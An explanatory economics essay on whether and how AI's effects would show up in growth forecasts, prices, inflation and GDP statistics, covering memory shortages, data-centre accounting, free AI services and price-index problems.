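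In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, based on recent AI trends, AI fully automates software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. Output then heads towards infinity within six years. Real output would hit some physical limit first, but the simulation is useful because it shows that explosive growth could require little automation outside software. They also find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

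*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines that condition for AI research itself. If AI can do a share α of research tasks, and L people do the rest, then even unlimited computing power can't raise research capacity above

L(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)).

With σ at 0.3, the limit is about 2.7 times what the people could do alone when AI does half the tasks, 27 times when it does 90%, and 720 times when it does 99%. So AI companies could speed up their research a great deal before automating all of it, but they would need to keep extending the range of tasks AI can do. They would also need to keep making the AI cheaper to run, or there would be too few automated researchers to use the new abilities. Growth slows if either kind of progress falls too far behind.

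Jones and Tonetti give an equation for how much warning we would have of an economic explosion. In it, output X grows according to dX/dt = cX^Φ, where c is a constant and Φ measures the strength of the feedback. Output grows at a steady rate if Φ is 1, but if Φ is greater than 1, the growth rate rises until output becomes infinite. The time left before that happens is 1/((Φ − 1)r), where r is the current growth rate. Φ is 2.06 in their computer-industry version, so growth of 10% a year would leave about 9 years, and growth of 30% would leave about 3 years. If Φ is 5, growth of 10% would leave two and a half years.

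On this curve, each doubling takes 2^(Φ − 1) times as long as the next. The four-year test therefore classifies the curve as "slow" if Φ is 3 or less. But an observer would need several years of figures to estimate Φ, because a single year of 10% growth is consistent with any value. By the time the estimate was reliable, much of the warning time would have passed.

### How far forecasts differ

Forecasts in Cunningham's collection of how much AI will add to annual growth range from 0.07 percentage points (Acemoglu) to 30 (the research group Epoch AI). *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) gives almost the same range. Between these extremes, the Penn Wharton Budget Model forecasts 0.15 points, the OECD 0.4 to 1.3 for the most exposed countries, and Goldman Sachs 1.5. The exact differences mean little, because the figures cover different countries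 and some measure total factor productivity while others measure labour productivity or GDP.

The largest numbers are also not really forecasts. Epoch's 30% is the total growth of world output by 2035 under its model's standard settings. Cunningham quotes the model's lead author, Ege Erdil, as saying that he did not personally expect that much growth in the United States over the next ten years. The 18% from Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh is growth in a scenario where AI automates all work within 20 years. Acemoglu assumed that AI would affect less than 5% of tasks in ten years. The estimates differ so much largely because they are for different kinds of AI.

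Cunningham accordingly thinks economists and AI researchers disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, tested this by asking people about the same AI. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, and 38 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. Each gave a forecast of US growth, and then another on the assumption of "rapid" progress, with AI surpassing people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. These are the median forecasts of annual growth:

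| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid progress | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |

The two groups' forecasts are surprisingly close, even for AI that outperforms people. Most of the disagreement was within each group, and most of that was about how very capable AI would affect the economy rather than whether it would arrive. This counts against Cunningham's explanation, at least among people willing to complete an eight-hour survey. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts to get their sample, so it may not represent either profession well. The medians also hide extreme forecasts, including some from AI experts who expect growth far above 10%.

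The economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance. They answered before AI systems produced most of the mathematical results of 2026, and some might now put it higher. But that alone would barely change their growth forecasts, since the median economist expected even rapid progress to add less than one percentage point to growth by 2030. If that forecast is right, AI could surpass people at most tasks while American growth stayed within its post-war range, and GDP figures would not clearly show it.

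## Would prices and spending shift before total output rises?

When investors expect a technology to be profitable, companies start buying the things it needs long before it has made anyone more productive. If suppliers can't quickly make more of those things, prices rise and other buyers get less, while total output may hardly change.

Suppose the world's factories can make 100 units of memory chips a year, and new factories take several years to build. Phone makers buy 70 units and data centres buy 30, at $1 each. Investors then become confident about AI, and AI companies use the money they raise to increase the data centres' order to 50 units. The factories can't make 120, so the price rises until phone makers cut their order to 50. If that happens at $2, spending on memory doubles from $100 to $200. Data centres get two thirds more memory and phone makers get 29% less, but the factories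 make as many chips as before.

The high price eventually attracts new factories, but these need builders, engineers and machines, many of which would otherwise have worked on something else. Total output rises only if the boom employs idle people and equipment or makes those already in use more productive. The same is true of specialists. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) lists top researchers and computing power as the largest costs of AI companies. A company that doubles its pay offer may hire a researcher away from a rival, but this does not increase the total number of researchers.

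### What Christiano and Yudkowsky expected

In his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano predicted a boom of this kind. He expected a massive expansion of chip manufacturing to bid up input prices, with speculative rises in the value of AI companies paying for much of the expansion. He expected spending to reach trillions of dollars, compared with about $100 billion a year on hardware research at the time. He thought steel output would probably stay flat because it would be cheaper to put all new manufacturing capacity into computers than to convert existing plants.

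Yudkowsky accepted that so much spending could add hundreds of billions of dollars a year to world GDP, but he expected bureaucratic obstacles to prevent much more. He noted that the market values of Tesla and Bitcoin had soared without much effect on housing or steel production. He also doubted that the investment would happen unless AI found huge profits that regulators couldn't block. Christiano replied that AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots and power lines, and that the whole world was unlikely to refuse to build them.

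Flat steel output would fit both views, so we couldn't use it to tell which is right. It is more useful to ask how much companies have spent and whether the effects have reached products unrelated to AI.

Spending has so far moved in the direction Christiano expected. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, puts global AI investment at about $500 billion and reports that the industry expects $3 trillion to $4 trillion by 2030. Yudkowsky had said spending and revenue in the trillions sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, so the growth since then counts somewhat against it. But $500 billion is only about 0.5% of world output. By "crazy", Christiano meant Google alone spending hundreds of billions of dollars just to automate AI research, while Google's parent company planned to invest about $75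 billion in total in 2025.

AI companies increasingly borrow to pay for their investment. According to Aldasoro and colleagues, they raised $243 billion from bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023. Borrowing to buy chips leaves fewer chips for everyone else, unlike a rise in Tesla's share price, which makes shareholders richer but doesn't by itself use up anything.

One of Christiano's price predictions has not come true so far. He said Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, was selling them at a tenfold markup, and that the markup would shrink as rivals such as Google caught up. He had already lost a similar bet over the previous year, when his semiconductor shares rose by 50% and Nvidia's by 70%. Google designs its own AI chips, but Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its products, rose from about 62% in the financial year that ended in January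 2021 to about 75% four years later. In January 2026, Carpinelli and colleagues still described the main parts of the AI hardware industry as oligopolies with high profit margins.

Christiano gave no firm date, so the markup could still fall. But his forecast that it would fall was in tension with his expectation that buyers would bid up input prices, because AI chips are one of those inputs and sellers of scarce goods can charge high markups. Rents show how scarce the chips have been. Carpinelli and colleagues report that a rack of 72 Nvidia chips cost about $4.5 million to install, including the building and cooling. Cloud companies charged $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year in rent for an equivalent rack, so one in constant use could pay for itself within a year.

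### Phones and computers

Memory is the clearest case of AI affecting other products. *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025), by the market research company IDC, describes how demand from AI data centres outran supply in late 2025. By August 2026, memory costs had risen by more than 300% in a year (IDC, 2026). *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises IDC's December forecast. Supply agreements and AI orders now take up about half of the available capacity for the two main types of memory. IDC doesn't expect the shortage to ease until the second half of 2028, partly because new capacity will probably go to AI and servers first.

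The table shows what this does to smartphones. The dollar figures for 2025 and 2026 follow from IDC's growth rates.

| | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1,267 million | 1,090 million | 953 million |
| Average price | $455 | $585 | $682 |
| Revenue | $577 billion | $638 billion | $650 billion |
| Revenue at the 2025 average price | $577 billion | $496 billion | $434 billion |

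Revenue rises by 13% over the two years while the number of phones falls by 25%. Someone who looked only at sales in dollars would think the industry was growing.

The last row overstates the fall in real output because the average price also rises when cheap phones disappear. If a shop sells one phone for $100 and another for $900, the average is $500. If it stops selling the cheap one, the average becomes $900 although no price has changed. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to 180 million in 2027. That drop exceeds the fall in total shipments, so shipments of phones above $200 would rise slightly. Some of these will be phones that used to cost less than $200, since IDC expects every major brand to raise prices by 10 to 30%.

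Personal computers show the same pattern. IDC expects shipments to fall by 13.9% in 2026 and 11.2% in 2027, to the lowest total since 2005, while prices rise by 15.7% in 2027. The shortage has lasted longer than forecasters expected. In February, IDC (2026) predicted that phone shipments would grow by 1.9% in 2027, but the December forecast was a fall of 12.6%.

These effects reach far beyond AI companies, as Christiano expected, but barely change total output. Even if the real output of phones fell by the full $143 billion in the table and nothing replaced it, world output would fall by only about 0.14%. The change matters much more to people who can no longer afford a phone.

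### Electricity and construction

Data centre owners can outbid most other buyers of electricity. In the example from Carpinelli and colleagues, electricity, maintenance, networking and other running costs come to about $0.2 million a year for a rack that rents for at least $6.6 million. Even if electricity made up all of that and its price doubled, the extra cost would be only about 3% of the rent. The owner would have little reason to use less electricity, so if supply is limited, households and factories must cut back or power companies must build more plants. Aldasoro and colleagues report that the AI boom has revived investment in electricity generation.

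American consumer electricity prices rose by 0.9% in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. October CPI Beats Forecasts as Electricity Prices Rise 0.9%* (2026). That is fast for a single month, but the figure doesn't show how much data centres contributed, because fuel costs, the weather and grid repairs also affect electricity prices. Electricity makes up roughly 2.5% of the consumer basket, so the rise added only about 0.02 percentage points to that month's inflation.

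Builders seem to have shifted from warehouses to data centres. *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* (Klein, 2025) found that growth in American data-centre construction was only enough to offset a slowdown in warehouse construction. Warehouse construction would probably have slowed anyway, because online shopping had returned to normal after the pandemic. Carpinelli and colleagues also found that investment in computers and software grew in 2025 while investment in housing and other buildings fell.

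A fall in housing investment could have causes other than data centres. Aldasoro and colleagues compared 32 economies and found that total investment, as a share of GDP, tended to be higher in countries that were better prepared for AI. They take this as a sign that the AI boom has not displaced housing or public investment. But the better-prepared countries might have invested more than others even without AI, so the boom could still have displaced some housing or public investment within them.

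### Higher input prices and general inflation

Higher prices for chips and phones are relative price changes, which don't necessarily lead to general inflation. If phones and computers account for 1.5% of household spending, a 20% rise in their prices raises the consumer price index by 0.3%, assuming all other prices stay the same. If devices then stay at the new price, they add nothing to inflation the following year. Households that spend more on a phone may also spend less on clothes and restaurants, which holds those prices down. AI can cause lasting inflation only if total spending keeps growing faster than total output.

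AI could raise spending and prices for a while before it raises total output, because AI investment adds to spending immediately and may add to output only years later. Aldasoro and colleagues therefore think AI could raise inflation before lowering it. They describe the effects so far as modest.

The latest American figures are high, but they don't reveal AI's share:

- **Twelve months to September 2026:** Consumer prices rose by 3.7%, as EconoTimes' *US consumer prices rise 0.4% in October from prior month* (2026) reports. The Commerce Department's price index for consumer spending rose by 3.6%.
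- **October:** Prices rose by 0.4% in the month, or by 0.3% without food and energy. If that 0.3% continued for a year, it would come to about 3.7%.

An AI effect of a tenth of a percentage point would be hard to find in monthly price changes, which ranged over the year from a fall of 0.42% in June to a rise of 0.87% in March (Brown (2026), *Price pressures persisted in October*). Fuel drove much of September's increase. October has no twelve-month inflation figure because a government shutdown interrupted data collection the year before (Cameron (2026), *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms*).

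Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, reports that many officials at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, nevertheless blame data-centre construction for faster price increases. The Fed raised interest rates in September and held them steady in October, and many officials then signalled support for raising them further.

The Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, had argued that AI would make the economy more efficient and let it grow without worsening inflation. In October he warned that rising AI spending could cause a "shock" to the economy and promised to contain inflation (Zahn, 2026, *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI ‘shock’ for economy*). In a speech on 16 November he said AI could raise growth well above its long-run average, but he did not mention inflation. Levin (2026), in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, calls the case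 for lower inflation a long-run bet and thinks AI is clearly adding to inflation now. AI could raise inflation now and lower it later, but the Fed has to set interest rates before it knows whether inflation will fall.

### Interest rates, cheaper AI and richer shareholders

Higher interest rates reduce some kinds of spending much more than others. One extra percentage point adds $45,000 a year to the cost of financing a $4.5 million rack, which is trivial if the rack rents for more than $6 million. It also adds about $3,000 a year to the interest on a $300,000 mortgage, which can stop a family from buying a house. When the Fed raises rates to hold down total spending, much of the reduction therefore falls on housing and ordinary business investment, and AI takes a larger share of the total. This makes an AI boom harder to see in total output the more closely a central bank keeps total spending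 on course.

Aldasoro and colleagues point out that strong growth could come from a temporary investment boom or from a lasting increase in what the economy can produce, and that central banks can't easily tell which. Central banks that overestimate the lasting increase keep interest rates too low and inflation rises, while those that underestimate it hold growth back unnecessarily.

A given amount of AI is becoming far cheaper, which works against inflation. Its price is falling even as memory becomes more expensive, because developers are getting more useful work out of each chip. The direct effect on consumer prices is small while households spend little on AI, and it depends on how statisticians adjust for quality. When a firm buys the AI, its customers pay less only if competition forces the firm to pass on the saving. Those customers can then spend the difference on something else,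 and real output rises if the workers and machines that the firm no longer needs are used to produce it.

Rising share prices push up total spending. Aldasoro and colleagues report that AI companies' share of the US stock market's value rose from 24% in 2022 to 40% in 2025, and that richer shareholders have been spending more. If AI raised the value of household shareholdings by $5 trillion and people spent three cents of each extra dollar, spending would rise by $150 billion, or 0.5% of a $30 trillion economy. If the economy had no spare capacity to meet this demand, much of it would lead to higher prices or more imports. A fall in share prices would reverse the effect, one of the risks Warsh described in November.

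In standard economic models, households that expect AI to make them richer spend more now, which raises inflation. Aldasoro and colleagues note that households worried about losing their jobs to AI might save more instead, which would weaken or reverse this effect.

### When better technology first reduces employment

When technology actually improves, rather than just being expected to, employment and investment may fall at first. Someone raised this in reply to Kokotajlo's essay on GDP, pointing out that steam engines, electric motors and computers all required costly reorganisation, so growth could slow before it sped up.

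Basu, Fernald and Kimball (2006), in *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?*, found a similar pattern. They built a measure of technological change that corrects for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. When technology improved, business investment and firms' use of labour and other inputs fell sharply. Output changed little at first and rose strongly only after several years.

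Slow price changes could explain this. Suppose a bakery with ten workers buys better ovens, so that nine can bake the same number of loaves. If it keeps its prices unchanged, it sells the same amount of bread and needs one fewer worker. Sales grow only once the bakery and its competitors cut their prices. A central bank could help by lowering interest rates, but if prices are slow to fall, inflation won't be low enough to show that a rate cut is needed.

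Business investment has risen during the AI boom so far, unlike in the pattern that Kimball and colleagues found. That makes sense if companies are mostly building for future demand. The pattern could still appear later, among firms that use AI to do the same work with fewer people. Output might then stay near its old trend for several years after those firms become more efficient.

### How a data centre enters GDP

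Statisticians can calculate GDP by adding up all spending on final goods and subtracting imports, because the spending includes goods made abroad. Suppose a country builds a data centre with 1,000 of the $4.5 million racks and imports all the servers, which account for about two thirds of the cost.

| Entry | Effect on GDP ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Investment in buildings, power and cooling | +1.5 |
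| Investment in servers | +3.0 |
| Imports of servers | −3.0 |
| **Total** | **+1.5** |

Investment rises by $4.5 billion but GDP by only $1.5 billion. Imports are subtracted in calculating GDP to remove the $3 billion of investment that other countries produced, not because they reduce the country's own output.

Chip design complicates this for the United States. Nvidia is American, but factories in Asia make most of its chips, and much of the server assembly also happens abroad. Suppose $1 billion of the $3 billion pays for American design work. If statisticians record that as an export, the data centre adds $2.5 billion to GDP. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that statisticians may not record all of it, and may mistake some servers for goods that firms use up in production. If all the servers were counted as imports but not as investment, the data centre would appear to reduce GDP by $1.5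 billion.

Data centre construction raises growth only while spending on it is increasing. If the country builds an identical data centre the next year, investment stays the same and adds nothing to growth. If it builds none, investment falls and subtracts from growth the $1.5 billion it added the year before.

By then the first data centre is selling computing power. At the rents above, it could bring in at least $6.6 billion a year, but the effect on GDP depends on who buys:

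- A household's chatbot subscription counts as consumption, and a foreign firm's purchase counts as an export.
- A domestic law firm's purchase is an intermediate input, so it adds nothing directly.
- An AI company that rents the racks to train a new model is doing research, which counts as investment even if nobody ever uses the model.

Carpinelli and colleagues conclude that services from new data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as building them did. They assume that a large share of these services goes to final uses such as consumption, exports and research. Their conclusion is uncertain because they know of no data on how much goes to each kind of buyer, and because rents could fall as more data centres open.

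GDP also doesn't subtract wear on equipment. If the servers in the example last five years, the owner must spend $600 million a year just to replace them, and GDP counts that spending as investment too.

### Why estimates for the United States differ

Published estimates of how much of America's 2025 growth came from AI range from a small fraction to nearly all of it. Carpinelli and colleagues quote estimates from the Harvard economist Jason Furman and the bank J.P. Morgan, and make two of their own. Klein instead compares the size of the economy with what it would have been if spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment had followed its earlier trend.

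| Estimate | Period | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | Share of the growth in demand due to computer equipment and software | 92% |
| J.P. Morgan | 2025 | Contribution of AI investment to growth | 1.1 points |
| Carpinelli and colleagues, by spending | First three quarters of 2025 | Technology investment minus technology imports | 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 points |
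| Carpinelli and colleagues, by industry | First two quarters of 2025 | Growth in the output of technology industries | 0.5 and 0.7 points |
| Klein, official data | Second quarter of 2025 | Increase in the level of GDP | 0.2–0.3% |
| Klein, adjusted | Second quarter of 2025 | The same, with big companies' investment fully counted | About 0.6% |

Imports explain much of the gap. Carpinelli and colleagues found that technology investment contributed more than one percentage point to growth in the first quarter before subtracting imports, and less than 0.3 points after. Computer purchases grew at an annual rate of 104% that quarter, while computer imports grew at 236%.

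The estimates also cover different things. Spending on computer equipment and software is about 4% of American GDP, but that includes office laptops and payroll programs. Aldasoro and colleagues put spending on data centres and factories for computer hardware at 0.8% of GDP. Counting the whole first category as AI spending gives a figure about five times as large as the second.

Expressing a contribution as a share of GDP growth can be misleading when growth is low. American GDP shrank at an annual rate of 0.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and grew at 3.8% in the second, an average of 1.6%. A contribution of one percentage point would be more than 60% of that average. In the third quarter, when GDP grew at 4.3%, the same contribution would have been less than a quarter of growth.

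Klein's estimate is higher because he thinks official figures miss some of the investment by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Adding missing imported servers to investment raises GDP by their full value if the accounts already subtract them as imports. If the import figures omit them too, correcting both entries leaves GDP unchanged. Some of the companies' spending is also outside the United States. Microsoft said only that more than half of its planned $80 billion would be spent in the country.

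None of these calculations measures how much smaller the economy would have been without AI. Some of the builders and engineers would have worked on other projects, and the Fed might have set lower interest rates, which would have helped housing. But the estimates based on investment leave out the extra spending by shareholders. AI's true effect on output could therefore be smaller or larger than its contribution in the accounts.

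The same problems apply to 2026. Carpinelli and colleagues expected investment to support growth at least as much as in 2025, because big technology companies had announced even higher spending. Aldasoro and colleagues found that AI investment helped explain why forecasters raised their 2026 growth forecasts for several countries. But spending contributes to growth only when it increases. If American spending on data centres and hardware factories rises from 0.8% to 1.2% of GDP in a year, it adds about 0.4 percentage points to growth, or 0.2 if half of the extra spending goes on imports. If the share stays at 0.8%, the spending adds almost nothing to growth.

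Imports cancel out in world GDP because one country's imports are another's exports. The whole $4.5 billion data centre counts towards world output, with the servers counted in the GDP of places such as Taiwan and Mexico. World figures can therefore show more of the investment boom than American ones, except where the boom displaces other production.

The exporting countries can gain more than their real GDP shows. Suppose a country makes 100 chips and sells them abroad for $1 each. If the price doubles, its real GDP stays the same because it still makes 100 chips, but it can buy twice as many imports. Aldasoro and colleagues report large gains of this kind in South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore. The gains are concentrated in a few companies. In South Korea, five firms earned 43% of export revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from 27% two years earlier.

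## Would GDP and price statistics record what AI produces?

A data centre adds to GDP while companies are building it. Once it is running, it produces answers, translations, computer programs and medical advice. How much of this output counts towards GDP depends on who uses it, who pays, and how statisticians measure prices.

### From the data centre to GDP

Suppose an AI company provides the same service to four users, and charges $1,000 a year when it charges at all.

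| User | What GDP records |
|---|---|
| A household that pays $1,000 | $1,000 of consumption |
| A law firm that pays $1,000 | Nothing extra, because its clients' fees already cover the cost |
| A student with a free account | No consumption |
| A household whose office software now includes the AI at no extra charge | The price of the office software, as before |

The law firm's row covers most use of AI at work. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) is a paper by three economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP. In its example, a software designer pays $25 to use an AI code generator for three months and makes a program that it sells for $100. GDP rises by $100, of which $25 comes from the AI company and $75 from the designer. If the generator saves the designer weeks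 of work, the gain is part of the designer's profit, but nobody can separate it from the rest.

How GDP counts software also depends on the length of the contract. The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter of the new international rules for GDP, treats a software licence of more than a year as an asset and most shorter ones as services. If the designer bought a two-year licence for $200, GDP would include an extra $200 of investment that year. If it paid for the same software at $25 a quarter over two years, it would still spend $200, but GDP would include nothing extra.

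Free accounts are the most obvious gap in what GDP records. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) reports that ChatGPT had about 15.5 million subscribers and 400 million weekly users in May 2025, so about 96% of users paid nothing. OpenAI's spending on these users doesn't put the service into GDP either. If OpenAI buys $10 of computing from a cloud company to answer a free user's questions, the cloud company's output rises by $10 and OpenAI's profit falls by $10, so the two changes cancel out.

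Statisticians could value a free AI service by counting the provider's costs as consumption, asking people what the service is worth to them, or using the price of the paid version. These methods would give very different results. At $20 a month, the price of OpenAI's standard subscription, the free accounts would have been worth $92 billion a year. If each account cost $1 a month to run, the cost method would give less than $5 billion. The $92 billion figure is surely too high, because the free users had chosen not to pay $20.

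AI built into other products is even harder to find in the statistics. Coyle and Poquiz mention search engines, Microsoft 365 and the coding site GitHub. In principle, statisticians should treat the added AI as a quality improvement, which would lower the product's measured price and raise its real output. Even if they did, the figures would not show which industries were using the AI.

Official statistical categories are too broad to isolate AI. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, note that the detailed US tables distinguish three types of powered circular-saw blade for woodworking but have no category that contains only AI. Business surveys usually record whether a firm uses AI, not how much it buys or for what purpose.

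### Work that changes or disappears

AI may also change how a firm works without much change in what it buys or sells. Coyle and Poquiz compare this to the arrival of steam power. A table of purchases between industries would have shown mills buying more steam engines and selling more cotton, but not that production had moved from cottages to factories. Detecting that move would have required counting factories and their workers.

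Their modern examples include the airline Qantas, which uses AI to plan routes that burn less fuel. If ticket prices stay the same, Qantas makes more profit and its fuel suppliers sell less. Statisticians record the same flights from less fuel as higher total factor productivity, but they can't tell from that measure whether AI, better weather or fuller planes caused the change.

Statisticians often measure the output of public services by what they cost. Suppose a benefits office spends $10 million a year processing claims, and AI lets it process the same claims for $5 million. Measured by cost, the office's output would appear to fall by half, even though claimants may be getting faster and more accurate decisions.

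With AI, people can stop buying some services altogether. A parent who asks a chatbot about a child's rash may avoid a $100 consultation. If the advice is equally good, the family has saved $100, but GDP no longer includes the consultation. The economists Hulten and Nakamura call this "output-saving" technical change. Coyle and Poquiz think it could lower measured output for a time even as people become better off, though they think total output may eventually rise.

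### What the 2025 rules change

The System of National Accounts sets the international rules for measuring GDP. The UN Statistical Commission unanimously adopted a new edition in March 2025, according to Finance Middle East's *New global economic measurement standards expand to cover AI*. The new edition makes AI easier to identify in the accounts but does not close most of the gaps described above.

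The new rules encourage countries to report AI as a separate item within software. This doesn't raise GDP, since software already counts as investment. But the rules also change how data is counted, which does raise GDP. If a company spends $10 million assembling data that it will use for several years, statisticians will now count that spending as investment instead of as a running cost. A background paper from the United Nations lists this change among those that could significantly affect GDP.

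GDP excludes free online services, but the draft chapter offers a separate extended account for countries that want to estimate the value of these services. The chapter describes cloud computing as mainly an intermediate input. The United Nations' *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation* proposes naming AI computing services in the same passage. Naming them would therefore help statisticians trace AI from one industry to another, but would not add most of it to GDP.

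The new edition still values software that a firm makes for itself at what it cost to make, a rule that could matter more as AI writes more software. Strassner's *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts* explains that statisticians apply the same rule to AI that a firm makes for itself, but use the market price for AI that it buys. If a bank used to pay programmers $1 million to write a program and now gets an equally good one from AI for $20,000, recorded investment falls by $980,000. Real investment stays the same only if statisticians also record that the price of such programs has fallen by 98%.

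Under the rules, countries should also count some overseas sales of goods that domestic firms design but don't manufacture. The United States doesn't do this, and Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) estimates that omitting Nvidia's chip design has lowered recent measured growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year.

### When a $1,000 service costs $10

In 2026, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, introduced the term "dark output" for AI work that has value but leaves little or no trace in the national accounts. Its *AI Dark Output* argues that such work could eventually make up most economic activity. The main example is a service that becomes so cheap that spending on it almost disappears.

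Suppose 100 households a year pay a lawyer $1,000 each for a will. An AI service then offers equally good wills for $10, and 300 households buy one.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wills | 100 | 300 |
| Sales, counted in nominal GDP | $100,000 | $3,000 |
| Real output if statisticians record the 99% fall in price | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Real output if they use the lawyers' price, still $1,000 | $100,000 | $3,000 |

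Suppose AI makes wills so cheap that three times as many people have one, while total sales of wills fall by 97%, from $100,000 to $3,000. The measured real output of wills either triples or collapses, depending on the price index. Households also have $97,000 left over. If they spend it on restaurant meals and the restaurants can find staff, nominal GDP returns to its old level. It stays lower if households save the money or if the lawyers who wrote wills remain out of work. Nominal GDP therefore needn't fall just because AI makes some services very cheap.

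SemiAnalysis also concludes that GDP falls by $9,990 when a firm replaces a $10,000 service from an outside supplier with $10 of AI, but GDP doesn't change if the firm's customers keep paying the same prices. The service was an intermediate input, so the supplier's contribution to GDP falls by $10,000, the AI company's rises by $10, and the firm's profit rises by $9,990. Nominal GDP falls only when the firm passes the saving on to its customers and they don't spend it elsewhere.

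The price index is the more serious problem. Statisticians can count screws, but legal work has no standard unit, so they usually estimate its real output by dividing what lawyers earn by an index of what they charge. SemiAnalysis points out that the consumer price index for legal services rose 4.6-fold between 1987 and 2024, although a basic will had become much cheaper. If AI takes over simple documents, lawyers are left with harder, more expensive work, so a survey of average fees could show prices rising. A careful survey would track the price of the same simple will over time, but if it covered only lawyers, it would still miss customers who had switched to AI.

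Other work gets done only because AI makes it cheap. SemiAnalysis gives the example of a literature review whose cost falls from $2,000 to $2, so people order one before every project. GDP records at most $2 for each review. Valuing them all at $2,000 would overstate their worth, because nobody would have paid that much for most of them. Each review is worth at least $2 to the person who orders it, and GDP leaves out any value above the price, called consumer surplus, as it does for every product.

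SemiAnalysis estimates that current AI could take over or assist with work that costs about $1.5 trillion a year in wages. It describes this work as exposed labour, not as output already missing from the statistics, and most of the evidence it has found is of AI helping workers rather than replacing them.

### How price indices deal with better products

Statisticians have adjusted prices for changes in quality for decades. The simplest method is to compare the price of an identical product at two dates. When products change too quickly for that, statisticians can estimate what buyers pay for each feature, such as a computer's memory or speed, and work out what the old combination of features would cost now. This is called hedonic adjustment. Conversable Economist notes that the American consumer price index for computers fell by about three quarters between 2005 and 2018. This means that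 a computer like the standard one of 2005 would have cost about three quarters less in 2018, not that shoppers were paying that much less for a computer.

New products cause a further problem because an index can't compare a product's price with its price in a year when it didn't exist. Statisticians add the product later, often after its price has fallen a long way. Suppose mobile phone service costs $100 a month when it first appears and $40 by the time it enters the index. The index misses the 60% fall, as well as the benefit of being able to buy a mobile phone at all. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) cites Jerry Hausman's finding that adding mobile phones late made official American telephone prices rise about 2.3 percentage points a year too fast. If telephone service took 2% of household spending, the error would have added less than 0.05 points to overall inflation.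 The same error in services that took 20% of spending would add almost half a point.

AI prices are harder to measure than those of computers or phones. Coyle and Poquiz note that hedonic methods work best for goods with stable, visible features, such as cars, while an AI service can improve month to month at the same price. Sellers may also use AI to charge each customer a different price, leaving statisticians no single price to track. In April 2026, Highfill and colleagues said that measuring AI prices would probably require private data until government agencies began to collect their own.

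In *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, BEA researchers Highfill and Samuels (2026) looked for AI's effect in existing price data by comparing the quarter of 61 private industries that used AI most with the rest. In 2022 and 2023, prices rose by an average of about 2.3% a year in the heavy users and 5.6% in the other industries. After allowing for each industry's earlier record and for changes common to all industries, they found that heavy AI use was associated with price growth about two percentage points a year lower. Labour's share of costs also fell in the heavy users relative to the others, and wages and materials contributed less to price growth.

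Highfill and Samuels do not claim that AI caused this, and the timing makes it doubtful. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so few firms can have used generative AI for most of the period. Inflation was also unusually high in those years, and the prices of food, fuel and materials moved sharply. Software and professional services use a lot of AI but relatively little food, fuel or materials. The result held when they identified heavy AI users from 2018 data instead of 2022 data, but this wouldn't remove the effect of inflation.

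In a companion paper, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) also had to estimate AI's effects indirectly. They want data on how much each industry spends on AI and a price index that holds AI's quality constant.

### An estimate of American AI production

Korinek and McKelvey built such an index. They estimated computing from electricity use, because AI companies don't publish how much computing they do. If a chip and its cooling use one kilowatt, a data centre that uses a million kilowatt-hours has run its chips for a total of a million hours. At a rent of $2 an hour for each chip, that computing is worth $2 million, whether or not anyone paid rent. Korinek and McKelvey made this calculation for the different types of chip in American AI data centres.

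| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | $37 billion | $90 billion | $219 billion |
| Computing done, in units of one Nvidia H100 chip | 1.1 million | 3.4 million | 10.7 million |
| Growth in quality-adjusted AI production | – | 2,290% | 2,271% |

Because the method measures computing instead of sales, it includes free accounts and the training that companies do for themselves. A second estimate, based on worldwide chip sales, gave broadly similar results after an adjustment for geography.

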